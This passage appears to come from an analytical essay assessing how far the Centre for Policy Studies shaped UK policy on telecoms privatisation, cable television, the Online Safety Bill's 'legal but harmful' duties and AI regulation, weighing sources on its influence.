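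The CPS wrote the paper at the request of Jenkin, the industry secretary, according to its *Reports of the Study Groups 1982* (1983). The request shows that he valued the CPS's advice, but also that he was already working on the subject. In it, the CPS called for an interim independent regulator to encourage competition, and Jenkin announced a new Office of Telecommunications. Officials had been discussing a regulator in June, so the paper did not give ministers the idea, though it may have helped them refine or defend their plan.

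The CPS's earlier work is better evidence of influence. In February 1981, more than a year before that Cabinet Office paper, a CPS study group on nationalised industries argued that BT was unlikely to provide an efficient service unless the government sold some or all of it. The group had discussed telecoms with Keith Joseph, the CPS's co-founder, who was then industry secretary. The group complained in the CPS's *Reports of Study Groups 1980-1981* (1981) that ministers accepted such sales in principle but gave them little priority.

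The group's reasoning was close to the case Jenkin later made. BT's borrowing counted as government borrowing, which ministers were limiting to bring down inflation. BT therefore had to fund about 90 per cent of its £2.2 billion investment programme from customers' bills. Once private investors owned most of the company, it could borrow without adding to the government's total. *The Privatisation of British Telecom (1984)*, a case study from the Institute for Government, found that ministers first wanted only competition, and that the need to pay for BT's modernisation encouraged them to consider a sale. The CPS had made that argument early, but the Treasury could see the same problem in its own accounts.

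John Redwood, a member of the study group, also went into government. A former member writing in Oxera's *The Thatcher privatisation legacy* (2018) says Redwood led the group's work with John Hatch, and calls the group a leading component of privatisation. In *Why I made the case for telecom privatisation*, Redwood recalls first putting the idea to Thatcher in the 1970s, when she replied that "they won't let me do that". In 1983 she brought him into Downing Street, where he worked on practical matters such as price controls and the future of phone boxes.

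Both accounts come from people who were promoting the policy at the time. Redwood took up the job after Jenkin's announcement, so his move is better evidence that the CPS affected how the government carried out the sale than that it caused the decision to sell. The earlier discussions with Joseph and Thatcher are more relevant to that decision, though Joseph was not an outsider whom the CPS had to persuade.

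The CPS had mixed results on cable television in the same period. Its communications group reported to Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, by the end of 1981. The CPS then submitted the group's work to the Hunt Inquiry, which was advising the government on cable. The CPS noted with satisfaction that the inquiry's report reflected its calls for rapid cabling, minimal regulation and advertising on cable channels. It also acknowledged that the inquiry did not take up its proposals for pay-as-you-view television or a single broadcasting regulator on the American model, which makes its assessment of its own influence more believable.

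### Online safety

In 2019 Theresa May's government proposed giving social media companies a legal duty of care towards their users, which an independent regulator would enforce. In February 2020 Boris Johnson's government said it preferred Ofcom, the communications regulator, for the job. The duty would cover some lawful material that might cause harm. The CPS objected in *Safety without Censorship*, published in September 2020. Cybersmile's *UK Government Warned That Online Harms White Paper Proposals Will Not Work* (2020) quotes the CPS paper's central principle: "If something is legal to say, it should be legal to type." The CPS argued that Parliament, not Ofcom or the companies, should decide what was harmful enough to ban.

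The draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021 would have given the largest platforms duties to deal with the harm that a post glorifying an eating disorder might do to adults, even if the post broke no law. Under the CPS's principle, Parliament would have to either make such a post a crime or leave adults free to publish it.

In November 2022 Sunak's government removed platforms' duties concerning lawful material seen by adults. The UK government's *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws* said platforms would instead have to enforce their own published rules consistently and give adults tools to avoid such material. Ministers had accepted the CPS's main objection two years after it was published, though they still expected platforms to act on lawful material.

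In December 2021 the committee of MPs and peers examining the draft bill, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, recommended deleting the clause on "legal but harmful" content and basing the law on criminal offences. In *Proper regulation won't suppress freedom of speech online*, Collins (2022) said he had read *Safety without Censorship* "with particular interest". But he was not a minister at the time, and he was writing for CapX, the CPS's own site. He attributed the recommendation to wide agreement among the committee's witnesses that the definition was unclear.

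The CPS may also have had an effect through other campaigners. *Right to Type* (2021), a report by the free-expression group Index on Censorship, urged ministers to adopt the CPS's proposals. The group promoted the report with a campaign called "Legal to Say. Legal to Type.", a name very close to the line in the CPS's paper.

Many others wanted the same change, however:

- Nine senior Conservatives wrote to the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, in July 2022 to demand it, according to Slaughter and May's *UK Government Scraps Controversial Proposals to Tackle Legal but Harmful Content Online*.
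- The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Online Safety Bill should be stripped back or abandoned entirely* argued that the bill should not try to protect adults from "all sorts of alleged harms".
- The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, feared that ministers would keep adding to the list of harmful content, as Evans (2022), in *British Government Replaces Online Safety Bill's "Legal but Harmful" Duties*, reported.
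- The Christian Institute's *Govt drops 'legal but harmful' wording from Online Safety Bill* pointed out that the deletion followed a meeting with the institute and other interested groups.

The government's announcement mentioned the concerns of free speech groups and members of the public but did not name any of them.

The CPS kept pressing ministers as the bill changed. By March 2022 they had limited the duties to defined types of lawful content. Robert Colvile, then the CPS's director, welcomed the attempt to narrow them but was still "deeply concerned", according to *Updated Online Safety Bill still risks 'chilling' impact on free expression*. One of his complaints was that the bill would burden thousands of small businesses.

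A second CPS paper, Feeney's *A censor's charter?* (2022), argued on 28 September that ministers should scrap the bill or seriously amend it. It came too late to start the change, because Liz Truss, who was briefly prime minister that autumn, had promised on 7 September to amend the bill to protect free speech, according to Index on Censorship's *The Way Forward* (2022). The paper's title also repeated a phrase used by the Conservative MP David Davis, who had called the bill a "censor's charter" at the launch of *Right to Type*, as City A.M.'s *David Davis* reported.

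The change may also have been smaller than it looked. In December 2022 Feeney told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he welcomed the removal but thought the bill's overall effect on free speech was about the same (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2022). Platforms still had to protect children from harmful content, and because they could not easily tell which users were children, he expected them to restrict what everyone saw.

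Lorna Woods, the law professor whose research led to the duty of care, told the same hearing that critics had exaggerated the original problem. She said the deleted duty had mainly required platforms to be open about their policies rather than to take lawful posts down. Feeney replied that large companies would have removed too much anyway. The CPS won the amendment, but it gained little of the freedom it wanted if Feeney was right about the duties to children. If Woods was right, the amendment removed a smaller threat to free speech than the CPS had described.

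*Safety without Censorship* came out early in the debate, people involved in the debate had read it, and ministers' decision to drop the duties partly matched what it proposed. This is reasonable evidence that the CPS contributed to the decision, but so many Conservative MPs and campaigners were making the same demand that ministers could well have dropped the duties without the paper.

### AI

The CPS's main paper on AI cannot have caused the pro-innovation approach, because the government published the policy 15 months earlier, in July 2022. Feeney told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had moved back to London that month, after ten years in or near Washington. There is no known CPS paper on AI regulation from before July 2022, and no known CPS response to the government's consultation on its 2023 white paper.

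The CPS might have had an older and less direct influence. In 1983 it had a study group on deregulation, formed in close consultation with trade ministers, which wanted lawmakers to use direct commands only as a last resort. Conservatives who absorbed this view over the following decades might have preferred light regulation of AI as a result. But the idea is too general to trace to one think tank, since the IEA and many others held it too. The match is also imperfect, because the group wanted to abolish rules or reduce their effects, while the pro-innovation approach kept the existing rules and asked regulators to apply them to a new technology.

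Sunak's record shows the limits of the CPS's influence more clearly. He agreed with the CPS that Britain should not rush into a general AI law, but disagreed about the danger AI posed. Within weeks of Feeney's paper, he had warned about losing control of AI, held the Bletchley Park summit and founded the AI Safety Institute.

The paper came too late to stop the summit, which Sunak had announced in June, and the CPS welcomed the summit as an opportunity anyway. The institute could not block a model's release, so it was less of a defeat for the CPS than a licensing system would have been. Still, the summit and the institute gave official weight to fears that the CPS had called overblown. A government that took its view of AI from the CPS would probably have focused on something else.

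### Access to the party

The CPS has access to Conservative politicians. In a 2019 poll by the research company ComRes, Conservative MPs rated it the most influential think tank. The CPS published that result itself. The poll measured MPs' general impressions, not the CPS's effect on any particular policy, so MPs might have been thinking of tax or housing rather than technology.

Colvile also helped to write the Conservative manifesto for the 2019 election while director of the CPS. The manifesto promised a law to make Britain the safest place in the world to be online, but the CPS spent much of the next three years criticising the bill that followed. Colvile's involvement did not guarantee that the party would adopt the CPS's position on technology, or that the CPS would defend what the party did.

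Sunak was guest of honour at the CPS's 50th anniversary dinner. His presence is evidence of a good relationship, but he had already shown he was willing to differ from the CPS on AI.

The CPS had more regular and detailed contact with ministers in the early 1980s. It described an energy group that discussed policy with the energy secretary present, and the programme for its February 1983 annual meeting listed Thatcher as a speaker. On AI, the closest known equivalent is the CPS's January 2024 event with the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart, and there is no sign that he left with a proposal.

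Nor did anyone play Redwood's part on AI. Feeney is not known to have worked for a minister.

The Conservatives have been in opposition since July 2024, and no known document shows the CPS helping to write their AI policy in that time. Without civil servants to develop policy, opposition parties often rely on think tanks, as the Conservatives did when Joseph and Thatcher founded the CPS. But the guests on CapX's 2026 podcast about AI came from two technology companies, not from the shadow cabinet.
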